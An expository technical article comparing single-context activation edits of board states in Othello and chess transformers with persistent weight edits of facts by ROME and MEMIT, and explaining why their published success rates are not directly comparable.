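# Persistent weight edits versus single-context activation edits as a confound when editing results are compared

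## The two kinds of edit and the comparison between them

Model editing changes what a trained neural network outputs by altering its internals directly, instead of retraining it or rewording its input. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, contains two kinds of numbers that can be edited: activations, which it computes anew for each input, and weights, which it stores and reuses for all inputs. Researchers who work on small transformers that play Othello or chess have mostly edited activations, changing which piece the model represents on a square in one particular game. Researchers who work on facts in language models have mostly edited weights, changing, for example, the city that a model gives for the Space Needle in every text it processes afterward.

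A change that exists only during one game has far fewer chances to go wrong than one that applies to every input. Both groups report their success in percentages, so readers may compare the figures without accounting for this difference. How much it matters depends on what happens inside a transformer when it makes a prediction.

### Activations and weights

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, a move in the Othello model, and a single character in the chess model. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the game models) and updates that vector layer by layer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, picture these vectors as a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Each cell holds an activation, which is the vector for one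 token at one layer. A single run over the input is called a forward pass. The network predicts the next token from the final layer's activation at the last token, and the activations do not persist after the pass ends.

The weights remain. They are the stored numbers that determine how each cell of the grid follows from other cells, and they are the same for every input until someone changes them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the rule for filling in the grid as

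$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. It is the sum of the vector from the layer below, the output $a$ of the layer's attention component, and the output $m$ of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The running sum across layers is called the token's residual stream.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. So if an experimenter alters one cell of the grid, the change can spread to higher layers of the same token and to later tokens, but what is computed for earlier tokens doesn't change.

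The MLP works on each token separately. A first weight matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function filters out weak entries, and a second matrix turns what is left into the addition $m$. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example of how such a block could hold a fact. Suppose one entry of the longer list is active whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Then a single large weight in the second matrix is enough to add "in San Francisco" to the residual stream. Facts are rarely stored this neatly in real models, but the best-known fact-editing methods do change the second matrix.

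*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), compares the context window, the text that a model can process at once, to working memory, and the weights to long-term knowledge. The analogy is loose but fits this case well enough, since the position in a game of Othello belongs to working memory and the location of the Space Needle to long-term knowledge.

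### A board position and a fact

Li and colleagues trained their network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from activations) could still recover the board state, meaning which disc is on each square. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found the same in a network trained on transcripts of human chess games.

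Such a network doesn't store a board but works out the position from the moves in each game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build this into their definition, under which a network contains a world model when a simple function can read a simplified state of the world off an intermediate stage of the computation. That stage depends on the input, so there is no board to edit without a game, which is why the board experiments edit activations. The experimenter runs the model on one game, shifts its activations in the direction that the probe associates with a different position, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the predicted moves suit the altered board. In the next game the model behaves as it did before. An edit that applies to one chosen input and leaves all others untouched is a single-context edit.

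Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Their experiments suggest that GPT models recall such facts in the middle-layer MLPs while processing the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites the second matrix of one of these MLPs so that the same subject leads to a new object. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and, according to *MEMOIR* (2025), scales to thousands of edits. Both methods make persistent edits, which stay in force for all later inputs.

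### Two sets of scores

Karvonen deleted a piece from the chess model's internal board in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. Of these moves, 92.0% were legal on the altered board. Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact benchmark into GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. After 100.0% of the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edited prompt, a measure called efficacy. The neighbourhood score, which is the share of prompts about other, similar subjects on which the old, correct answer was still more probable, was 75.4%. For example, after an edit that changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model should still give Robert Millikan's field as physics.

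| Edit | Measure | With the edit (%) | Without the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess board edit (Karvonen) | Sampled moves that are legal on the altered board | 92.0 | 40.5 |
| ROME (Meng and colleagues) | Efficacy | 100.0 | 22.2 |
| ROME (Meng and colleagues) | Paraphrase score: as efficacy, on rewordings of the prompt | 96.4 | 24.7 |
| ROME (Meng and colleagues) | Neighbourhood score | 75.4 | 78.1 |

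The weight edit scores higher than the board edit on the edited prompt, and rewording the prompt lowers its score only slightly. The board edit looks better only in comparison with the weight edit's neighbourhood score of 75.4%. Most of that 24.6% shortfall was there before the edit, since the unedited GPT-2 XL already fails on 21.9% of the neighbourhood prompts. One ROME edit adds a net 2.7 percentage points, so reading 75.4% as "the edit damages a quarter of the related facts" overstates the damage about ninefold.

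The measures also use different scales. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, and any of them counts as a success for the board edit. Efficacy compares only the new answer with the old one, so an edit can succeed even if the new answer isn't the model's most probable continuation. Board edits have no neighbour score, but an edit that exists only during one game cannot affect another, so on other games the model would score exactly what it scores unedited. A board edit can still have side effects within its own game. Karvonen found that deleting one pawn made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

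A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the observed difference by itself. Comparing board edits with fact edits has this problem. The board experiments changed activations for a moment, while ROME changed weights permanently. A worse result for ROME could therefore come from rewriting weights or from leaving the change in place while the researchers tested other prompts. The subject matter and network size also differ (games versus language, and 50 million weights versus 1.5 billion), and a fair comparison would have to deal with those confounds as well.

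### Who makes the comparison

Published papers do contrast the two kinds of edit, usually in a paragraph on related work. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced a way of steering a language model towards truthful answers, classes its method as activation editing and calls this family "adjustable and minimally invasive". It cites an earlier example by Li and colleagues from 2023, very probably the Othello-GPT study, which other researchers also cite under that year. It contrasts this family with weight editing, citing the ROME paper as an example, and says that some weight-editing methods reduce a model's general robustness. An activation edit has an obvious advantage there because someone can switch it off at will.

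Other works distinguish the two kinds of edit without ranking them. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) lists interventions on activations under one heading and ROME under another, for parameters (weights). *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) edits representations and describes the model-editing literature as closely related. Some papers also try to explain both kinds with one theory. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) connects activation steering, which adds vectors, with model editing, which changes matrices. *Why Steering Works* (2026) expresses steering and several kinds of weight update in a single formula, in which they differ only in the component they alter.

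All of these compare families of methods. Comparing the legal-move rate of a board edit with ROME's scores goes a step further, and readers are led to do so because researchers in both areas claim to edit what a model represents. Beckmann and Queloz, for example, discuss facts held in MLP weights together with the Othello board, as the static and dynamic forms of what they call "state-of-the-world understanding". They have good reasons for this grouping, but it naturally leads readers to wonder which of the two is easier to change.

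### Place, duration and trigger

The distinction between activation edits and weight edits is about which numbers the experimenter changes. It is often also taken to mean that activation edits are brief and weight edits lasting, and that the experimenter chooses when to apply an activation edit, while a weight edit applies automatically. These three properties are separate, and existing methods combine them in other ways.

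Weight edits usually last longer than activation edits. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes memory in weights as "more persistent than activation memory" because it affects future inference. But there are exceptions in both directions. GRACE, an editor described in *MEMOIR*, keeps a list of stored keys, each paired with a value. When the model runs, GRACE overwrites the output of an intermediate layer with the value whose key is closest. The weights never change, yet the edit lasts as long as the list stays attached to the model. Conversely, ROME's weight edits were short-lived in *SAKE* (2025), which compares an activation-based fact editor with ROME and MEMIT. The experimenters reloaded the original model after each ROME edit and its test prompts, so each edit lasted for only a few inputs. Even in a deployed model, a weight edit persists only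 until the weights change again, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later training can overwrite it.

For the simplest edits, it hardly matters whether the change is made to the weights or the activations. Karvonen points out that adding a fixed vector to the residual stream is equivalent to adding it to the bias of an MLP, a stored constant that the MLP adds to its output for every token. Karvonen used the bias to raise or lower a chess model's playing strength, and the change applied at every character of the game record.

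The trigger is whatever decides on which inputs, and how strongly, an edit takes effect. In a board edit the trigger is a person, who selects the game and the square. A vector in the bias has no selectivity, because every token gets the same push. ROME lies somewhere between, and the formula for its edit makes clear why. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) writes the new matrix as

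$$W' = W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are two fixed vectors. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of numbers that reaches this matrix for some token, the edit adds $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{u})$ to the output. The direction of the addition never varies. Its size is the number $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{u}$, and ROME chooses $\mathbf{b}$ so that this number is large when the token ends the name of the edited subject. For any other token the number is whatever the multiplication happens to give, which is seldom exactly zero.

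Recent work on editing treats this property as a separate problem, under various names. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term "scope decision" for the question of whether a stored edit applies to a given query. *Steer2Edit* (2026), a method for converting steering vectors into weight edits, distinguishes the direction an edit modifies from when the input activates it and how strongly it acts on each component.

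The distinction affects how to read the neighbourhood score. ROME changes only that one matrix, so when an edit to Pierre Curie alters the answer about Robert Millikan, $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ must have been too far from zero somewhere in the prompt about Millikan. The edit could affect that prompt because the changed matrix was still in place, but the error was one of selection. An equally persistent edit with a perfect trigger would not have changed the answer about Millikan. A board edit is never tested in this way, because a person has already decided where it applies.

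## Board-state edits in Othello and chess models

To change the disc on a square, an editor must first find which numbers in the network represent it. Li and colleagues used probes to find them in a version of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network trained on 20 million randomly generated legal games. Each probe is a small network that takes the activation for the latest move after one of these layers and returns three probabilities for every square (empty, black disc, white disc). The most accurate probe, at the seventh layer, got 1.7% of the squares wrong.

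### From reading the board to changing it

Training a probe means adjusting the probe's weights until its output matches the real board. For the edit, Li and colleagues kept those weights fixed and adjusted the activation instead, until the output matched a board of their own choosing:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $p_\theta(x)$ is the board that the probe decodes from it, and $B'$ is the target board, which differs from the real one on a single square. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the decoded board and the target. Its derivative with respect to $x$ points in the direction that increases the mismatch fastest, so a step in the opposite direction, scaled by $\alpha$, brings the decoded board closer to the target. After enough steps, the decoded board has, for example, a black disc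 on E6 instead of a white one.

One activation represents all 64 squares in 512 numbers, so an edit meant for E6 can also alter how other squares are represented. A penalty on these unintended changes, tested at nine strengths, had no clear benefit.

The experimenters edited the activations of the latest move's token, from which the network predicts the next move, and left those of earlier tokens unchanged. They ran the network as usual up to layer 4 and edited the activation there. Layer 5 then computed its output from the edited vector, they edited that output too, and so on through layer 8, for a total of five edits in one forward pass. Two of the paper's appendices give layer 5 as the starting point.

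### Scoring an edited board

Li and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 test cases. Each case consists of an unfinished game, a square and the new content of that square. Legal play could have produced the altered boards in the "natural" set but not those in the "unnatural" set, so the unnatural boards cannot have occurred in training.

Suppose six moves are legal on the altered board. The experimenters compare these with the six moves to which the edited model gives the highest probability. Each illegal move on the model's list counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from it. Since the lists are equally long, each illegal move leaves out a legal one and so adds two errors.

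The edited model averaged 0.12 errors on the natural cases and 0.06 on the unnatural ones. The unedited model, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59. An average of 0.12 is about 120 wrong squares in 1,000 cases, so the list of predicted moves was perfect in roughly 88% of cases or more. Changing one disc alters the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, so even a model using the wrong board makes few errors.

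Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to make the same change. Linear probes, which only multiply the activation by a matrix, had performed poorly at telling black discs from white ones, with an accuracy of about 75%. When Nanda and colleagues labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead, from the point of view of the player about to move, the accuracy rose to 99.6%. A linear probe supplies one fixed direction for each square and each possible content, so the edit reduces to an addition:

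$$x' = x + \alpha \, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. The researchers added it at every layer. This edit worked about as well as gradient descent for flipping a disc, and better for erasing one.

| Edit | Average errors with the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, natural boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues, unnatural boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
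| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 0.10 | 2.723 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Nanda and colleagues, edits after move 30 | 0.112 | 1.988 |

These figures all come from the network trained on random games. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried the same techniques on an Othello network trained on games between people.

The error count also depends only on which moves rank highest, not on how the model spreads its probability over them. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a new network on the same kind of data and compared its whole output with the ideal one, in which every legal move is equally likely. A gradient edit modelled on that of Li and colleagues reduced the error over the whole output by 72%. That is a strong effect, but more than a quarter of the error remains,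 which a score of 0.12 does not show.

### Later layers undo the edit

Li and colleagues edited the same token five times because later layers can push the edited vector back towards the real board. An edit made at layer 4 is still in the residual stream at layer 5, but attention in layer 5 also brings in information from the unedited tokens of earlier moves, which still encode the game as it was really played.

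Appendix D of the paper gives an example of this. The researchers flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the probe then read the new colour. At the next layer, before they edited again, the probe read the original colour. They repeated the edit at that layer and the ones above it, and after a few rounds the network stopped restoring the original colour.

Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. They offer two hypotheses. One is that information written by earlier layers remains in the residual stream and later layers keep using it. The other is the Hydra effect, a kind of self-repair that other researchers had observed in language models, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance in earlier ones.

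An experiment by Brodjian and colleagues helps show at which layer the correction happens. They blocked attention to earlier tokens from a certain layer upward and measured how much the network's loss rose from its baseline of about 2.03 nats. Blocking it in the last two layers raised the loss by only 0.013 nats. Blocking it from layer 6 raised the loss by 0.076, and from layer 5 or lower by more than 0.258. So the network has extracted most of the information it needs from the move list by about the fifth layer. This suggests that the corrections in Appendix D stopped because the upper layers draw little information from earlier moves. Li and colleagues describe the network as becoming more convinced of the new colour, but the same readings would appear if it had just finished extracting information from the move list. The two papers studied separately trained networks, so the match between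 the layers is only approximate.

If that is right, a single edit at the right depth should work, and Brodjian and colleagues found that it does. They used a linear probe to edit the activation once, then scored the network's predictions from −1 (they fit the real board) to +1 (they fit the altered one), counting only the squares whose legality the edit changes. The network scored −0.93 without an edit and +0.82 with one edit at the best depth and strength. The best place to edit was after the fourth layer, and edits after the sixth layer or later failed.

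Edit strength probably accounts for much of the difference between this result and the finding that several layers need editing. Brodjian and colleagues tried multipliers up to 100 for their single write, and Karvonen found in chess that an edit at one layer has to be stronger than one spread over several. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, the later paper by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, also notes that an edit at one layer had some effect in the original Othello experiments. In their explanation, repeating the edit helps because several layers build the board and several use it, so reading the board at one layer is easier than controlling it from there.

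Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, had earlier tested single-layer edits differently. They took a game and two possible next moves, ran the network on the game with the second move, and replaced the activation with one that their probe associates with the board after the first move. If the edit works, the predictions should resemble those that follow the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect at the last two layers, although the probe decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

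Hazineh and colleagues suspect that late in the game the network may rely on surface statistics instead of the board. Nanda and colleagues' result for edits after move 30 (0.112 errors compared with 1.988) counts against the strong version of this idea, since the board still controls the predictions when the experimenter edits every layer. However, Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so an edit at one middle layer may come too late.

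Network size also matters. A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the full network. A single-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board from it, but editing had no effect. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that such a shallow network doesn't use its board representation. The experiment can't quite establish that, because an edit after the only layer, like an edit after the last layer of the full network, leaves no further layer to act on it.

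### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen applied the linear version to chess. The probes sort squares into 13 classes (six kinds of piece for each side, and empty), and the most accurate probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly. In each test position, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move, for example a pawn on C2. The edit subtracts the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream and leaves the written record of the game unchanged. The network then samples five moves from its own probabilities.

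On the board without the piece, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal with the edit and 40.5% without it. For an 8-layer network, the rates were 90.4% and 41.0%. The rates without the edit are low by design, because the deleted piece is the one the network would otherwise have moved. An edit that merely stopped the network from moving that piece would therefore also lead to far fewer illegal moves. But the edited networks also made moves that are legal only once the piece is gone, such as moving the queen to the vacated square. This is a better sign that the edit changed the network's internal board. On the original board, only 85.4% and 81.8% of the edited networks' moves were legal, down from nearly 100%.

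The chess measure is more lenient than the Othello one because any legal move counts as a success, while the Othello count requires the full set of legal moves. But it is also stricter, because Karvonen samples from the whole distribution, so an illegal move with a small probability will sometimes be chosen. In Othello, such a move adds no error as long as it ranks below the legal ones. The chess success rate of 92.0% and the Othello average of 0.12 errors therefore don't show in which game editing works better.

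Chess shows the same dependence on depth. With an edit at one layer of the 8-layer network, Karvonen measured these rates of legal moves:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

A single edit works best at the fifth layer (which the paper calls layer 4, evidently counting from zero), where it comes within five percentage points of the edit across several layers. At the last layer, it barely changes the result from the unedited network's 41.0%. At the first two layers, it does worse than no edit, probably because the network has not yet worked out the board there and a strong edit only damages what later layers need.

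The success of an edit also depends on its strength. Karvonen used one strength for all positions in the main experiment. Searching for a separate strength in each position raised the rate of legal moves from 92% to about 98%. Karvonen presents this as an upper bound because the search uses the outcome to choose the setting. A more practical rule, which sets the strength so that the probe's output reaches a fixed target, did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than the single strength. A suitable strength therefore usually exists, but no one has shown how to pick it without checking the outcome.

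There is less evidence on side effects. Karvonen illustrates the blurring of the other pawns with one position, in which the C2 pawn was deleted, and reports no average for how much an edit disturbs the remaining pieces. Some of the 8% of moves that stay illegal may result from such blurring, and some from edits too weak to remove the piece.

### Readable boards that resist editing

Later work has found board representations in more networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and report that all of them learned similar board features. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied networks that learn several variants of the game at once. They edited the board representations by adding probe vectors at all eight layers. Vectors from the classic game could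 also edit boards in another variant with comparable accuracy, even where the two sets of vectors were only moderately similar. They caution that editing every layer gives the strongest steering but may steer too much.

However, the board can be readable without being editable, as in the last layers of Othello-GPT. Brodjian and colleagues tested this more systematically by changing the game's rules while keeping the network design, training and editing methods the same. In one variant, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and captures still flip discs. A linear probe read the board almost as well as in the standard game, but the linear edit's score fell from +0.82 to +0.35 and the gradient edit's from +0.83 to −0.06.

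In another variant, discs never flip, so every game fills the same checkerboard pattern and a disc's position alone determines its colour. The probe was perfectly accurate, but every edit failed, with scores between −0.93 and −0.97. The paper's explanation is that training never required the network to represent colour separately from position. The training games contain no evidence of what would follow if a disc had the other colour.

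The board-state edits all lasted for one prediction, yet their scores ranged from almost complete success to complete failure, so differences in persistence can't explain the range. Whether legal play can produce the edited board doesn't explain it either, because in standard Othello the edits worked about equally well on boards that it can and cannot produce. Before blaming persistence for a weak fact edit in a language model, one would have to know whether the model represents that fact in a form that an edit can change.

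### How long an edited board lasts

In Othello, an activation edit is tested in a single forward pass, because a move is one token and the score depends on one prediction. When the network runs again with another move added to the list, the edited disc returns to its original state.

The chess network generates its moves one character at a time, so a knight move such as Nf3 needs three forward passes, and the piece comes before the square. For the whole move to suit the altered board, the edit should be active in each pass. Karvonen describes sampling moves from the "modified model", which suggests that it was, but doesn't specify at which characters the subtraction is applied, although the paper does specify this for the vector that changes playing strength. Even if the board edit does stay active for a whole move, it lasts only because the program reapplies it at each pass.

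Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues, and Karvonen score only the next move after a board-state edit and report no test of whether the edit persists into later moves. Brodjian and colleagues also limit their Othello results to a single step, and they name longer sequences as the natural continuation.

They do report a test of this kind in another setting, an artificial world called Rayworld. Two discs drift at constant speed, and the network receives each frame as a row of brightness values and has to predict the next one. The edit moves one disc to a new place. Across the test's 32 cases, the next predicted frame matched the edited world well, scoring +0.61 on the same scale from −1 to +1. One frame later the score was −0.63, so the prediction had mostly returned to the unedited world. By then the newest frame in the network's input was its own edited prediction,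 but every earlier frame still showed the disc on its old path, and these old frames outweighed the new one.

That result over two frames resembles what happens in Othello-GPT over two layers. In both cases, the experimenter changes the newest position, and the network restores the old state from earlier, unedited positions. Walker and Lyons (2026) describe the underlying property in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, a benchmark for tracking chess positions. A transformer can go back to all earlier moves at every step, whereas a recurrent network has to compress them into a state that it passes on. An edit to a recurrent network's state might therefore last longer.

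To make the edit in Rayworld last, Brodjian and colleagues calculated where the moved disc would have been in every earlier frame, had the network regenerate those frames to match, and then let it continue from them. The disc now stayed on its new path. The method requires motion that can be run backwards, and small errors in the regenerated frames may add up over longer sequences.

Othello has no such workaround in general. An experimenter can give the network a list of moves that leads to a natural board, but that is a new input, not an edit, and no such list exists for an unnatural board. An experimenter could also store the edited activations and let the next token read them, as programs that generate text often do to save time. The network would then have one token that reflects the altered board and some twenty that reflect the real one. The Rayworld result makes a lasting effect seem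 unlikely, but in that case the network received only the edited prediction, not the edited activations.

The remaining option is to edit again at every move, but the same vector won't work every time. The directions that Nanda and colleagues found represent "mine" and "yours", which swap with each turn, so a vector that makes the disc on E6 black when Black is about to move makes it white one move later. The players can also capture the disc in the meantime, which changes the colour it should have. To make the altered board last, a researcher would have to follow the game on that board, work out what the square should contain after every move, and choose the vector to match.

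## How ROME and MEMIT make a change permanent

An edit to the network's internal Othello board has to be reapplied repeatedly, because the network recomputes the position from the list of moves. A fact edit in the weights persists because the changed matrix acts every time the subject's name comes up. ROME and MEMIT both first freeze the model and search for an activation that makes it give the new answer. They then change the weights so that the model produces this activation without further intervention.

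ROME first edits an activation and then edits the weights, and later papers describe the same two steps. *AnyEdit++* (2026) names them "Vector Optimization" and "Weight Modification", and *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) presents the whole procedure as a two-step form of fine-tuning. The first step has changed little since ROME. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) still freezes the model and adjusts one token's activation by gradient descent until the new answer becomes likely.

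### Finding the vector

Meng and colleagues used a separate activation experiment, causal tracing, to choose where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements that it completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then kept the noise, restored a single activation from the undisturbed run, and recorded how far the probability recovered. The recovery was especially large at the subject's last token, where restoring the activation near the 15th of the 48 layers raised the average to 15.0%. Further tests suggested that this effect came from the MLPs at that token rather than from attention, so ROME edits one MLP, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

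Suppose the edit should move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", replaces the MLP's output at the last token of "Space Needle" with a trial vector $z$, and lets the remaining layers run. Gradient descent adjusts $z$ to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{m:=z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

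The first term is small when the model, with $z$ in place, gives the new object $o^*$ (Paris) a high probability after the prompt $p$. Each $x_j$ is a short random text in front of the prompt, so the same vector has to work in various contexts. The second term compares the model's predictions for a prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", with and without the substitution. It penalises vectors that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The search takes at most 20 steps, stops early once the loss reaches 0.05, and returns $v^*$.

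At this point every weight still has its old value. An experimenter who stopped here would have a single-context edit much like a board edit. The experimenter has chosen the input, the token and the layer, and on the next run without the substitution the model would again place the Space Needle in Seattle.

The search for $v^*$ has a different target from a board edit. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation until a probe decoded the desired board, then checked the predicted moves. ROME's search directly optimizes the model's answer, which is also what efficacy measures, and this accounts for part of its high efficacy. But $v^*$ has to work when many different random texts precede the prompt, while a board edit can succeed with a vector that works for only one position.

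### Writing the vector into the weights

For each token, the MLP's second matrix $W$ receives a list of numbers $k$ and outputs $Wk$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ a key and $Wk$ a value, because they treat the matrix as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600. To get the key $k^*$ for the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on random texts that end with the name and averages the keys at the last token. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase score and neighbourhood score) fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

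The new matrix $\hat{W}$ has to return $v^*$ for $k^*$. Many matrices would do so, and ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

The matrix $C$ represents the ordinary keys. Up to a constant factor that cancels out, its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of key entries $i$ and $j over 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so it is large when the two entries tend to be active together. The formula has the form $W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$ introduced earlier, with $\Lambda$ as $\mathbf{a}$ and $C^{-1}k^*$ as $\mathbf{b}$. The write is a single calculation without further training, and a whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

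### A fixed vector with a linear trigger

The same formula determines what happens to every other key. Multiplying the new matrix by any key $k$, and using the fact that $C$ is symmetric, gives

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (v^* - Wk^*)\,g(k), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write ROME's update in nearly this form, with the fraction as a separate factor. The vector $v^* - Wk^*$ is the difference between the new and old outputs for the subject, and $g(k)$, which equals 1 at $k^*$, is the fraction of that difference a token receives.

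So the permanent edit adds a fixed vector, and $g(k)$ determines which inputs and tokens it affects. In the first half of ROME, the experimenter chooses the input and token.

An example with only two entries per key shows how the trigger behaves. Let the edited subject's key be $k^* = (1, 0)$, and let the two entries often be active together in ordinary text:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{4}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

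The factor 4/3 cancels, and the trigger becomes $g(k) = k_1 - 0.5\,k_2$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, with no relation between the entries, the trigger would be $k_1$.

| Key | Share of the change received | Share if $C$ were the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same subject in a paraphrase, (0.95, 0.31) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Neighbouring subject, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
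| Unrelated subject, (0, 1) | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The neighbour's key has a strong second entry. Since the two entries usually occur together, its first entry is only weak evidence of the edited subject, so the trigger discounts it. This reduces the neighbour's share from 0.80 to 0.50, but it also reduces the paraphrase's share from 0.95 to 0.80, and the unrelated key now gets a push in the opposite direction.

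The correction reduces the average disturbance to ordinary text. For each ordinary key $k$, the squared disturbance to the output is the squared length of $v^* - Wk^*$ multiplied by $g(k)^2$. Once $v^*$ is fixed, the average disturbance depends only on the average of $g(k)^2$, which ROME's formula makes as small as possible while keeping $g(k^*) = 1$. In the example, this average is 0.75, compared with 1.00 for the trigger $k_1$. The guarantee covers only the average, so a particular neighbour can still receive a large share of the change.

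The push on a token is proportional to $g(k)$, with no threshold, so even a small match has an effect. Doubling a token's key doubles the push. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), which studies repeated edits, similarly concludes that an edit leaves other knowledge untouched only if the representations of that knowledge are orthogonal (at right angles) to that of the edited fact. The right angle has to take $C$ into account. In the example, the key (0, 1) is at an ordinary right angle to $k^*$ but still receives −0.50, while the key (0.5, 1) receives nothing.

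Attention never carries information backwards, so the key at the end of the name "Space Needle" depends only on the words up to that point, not on whether "is located in" or "has a height of" follows. If the words before the name are the same, a question about the height triggers exactly as large a push as one about the location.

Only $v^*$ can limit the effect on the subject's other properties, so the search for it includes the term for "Space Needle is a". That term isn't always enough. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a longtime standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this kind of damage essence drift.

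### The CounterFact scores

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether an edit applies to rewordings and leaves similar subjects unchanged. Each of the benchmark's 21,919 records contains a false fact, to which the unedited model usually assigns a lower probability than to the true one. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara. The researchers chose subjects that share the true answer because they expected such subjects to have similar representations and so to be most at risk of being changed by the edit.

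"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports results for 7,500 edited facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It gives both the share of successes and the average margin, which is the probability of the desired answer minus that of its rival, in percentage points. The desired answer is the new one on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and the old one on neighbourhood prompts.

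| Measure | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after ROME | GPT-J before | GPT-J after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (%) | 22.2 | 100.0 | 16.3 | 99.9 |
| Efficacy margin | −4.8 | 97.9 | −7.2 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrase score (%) | 24.7 | 96.4 | 18.6 | 99.1 |
| Paraphrase margin | −5.0 | 62.7 | −7.4 | 74.1 |
| Neighbourhood score (%) | 78.1 | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.9 |
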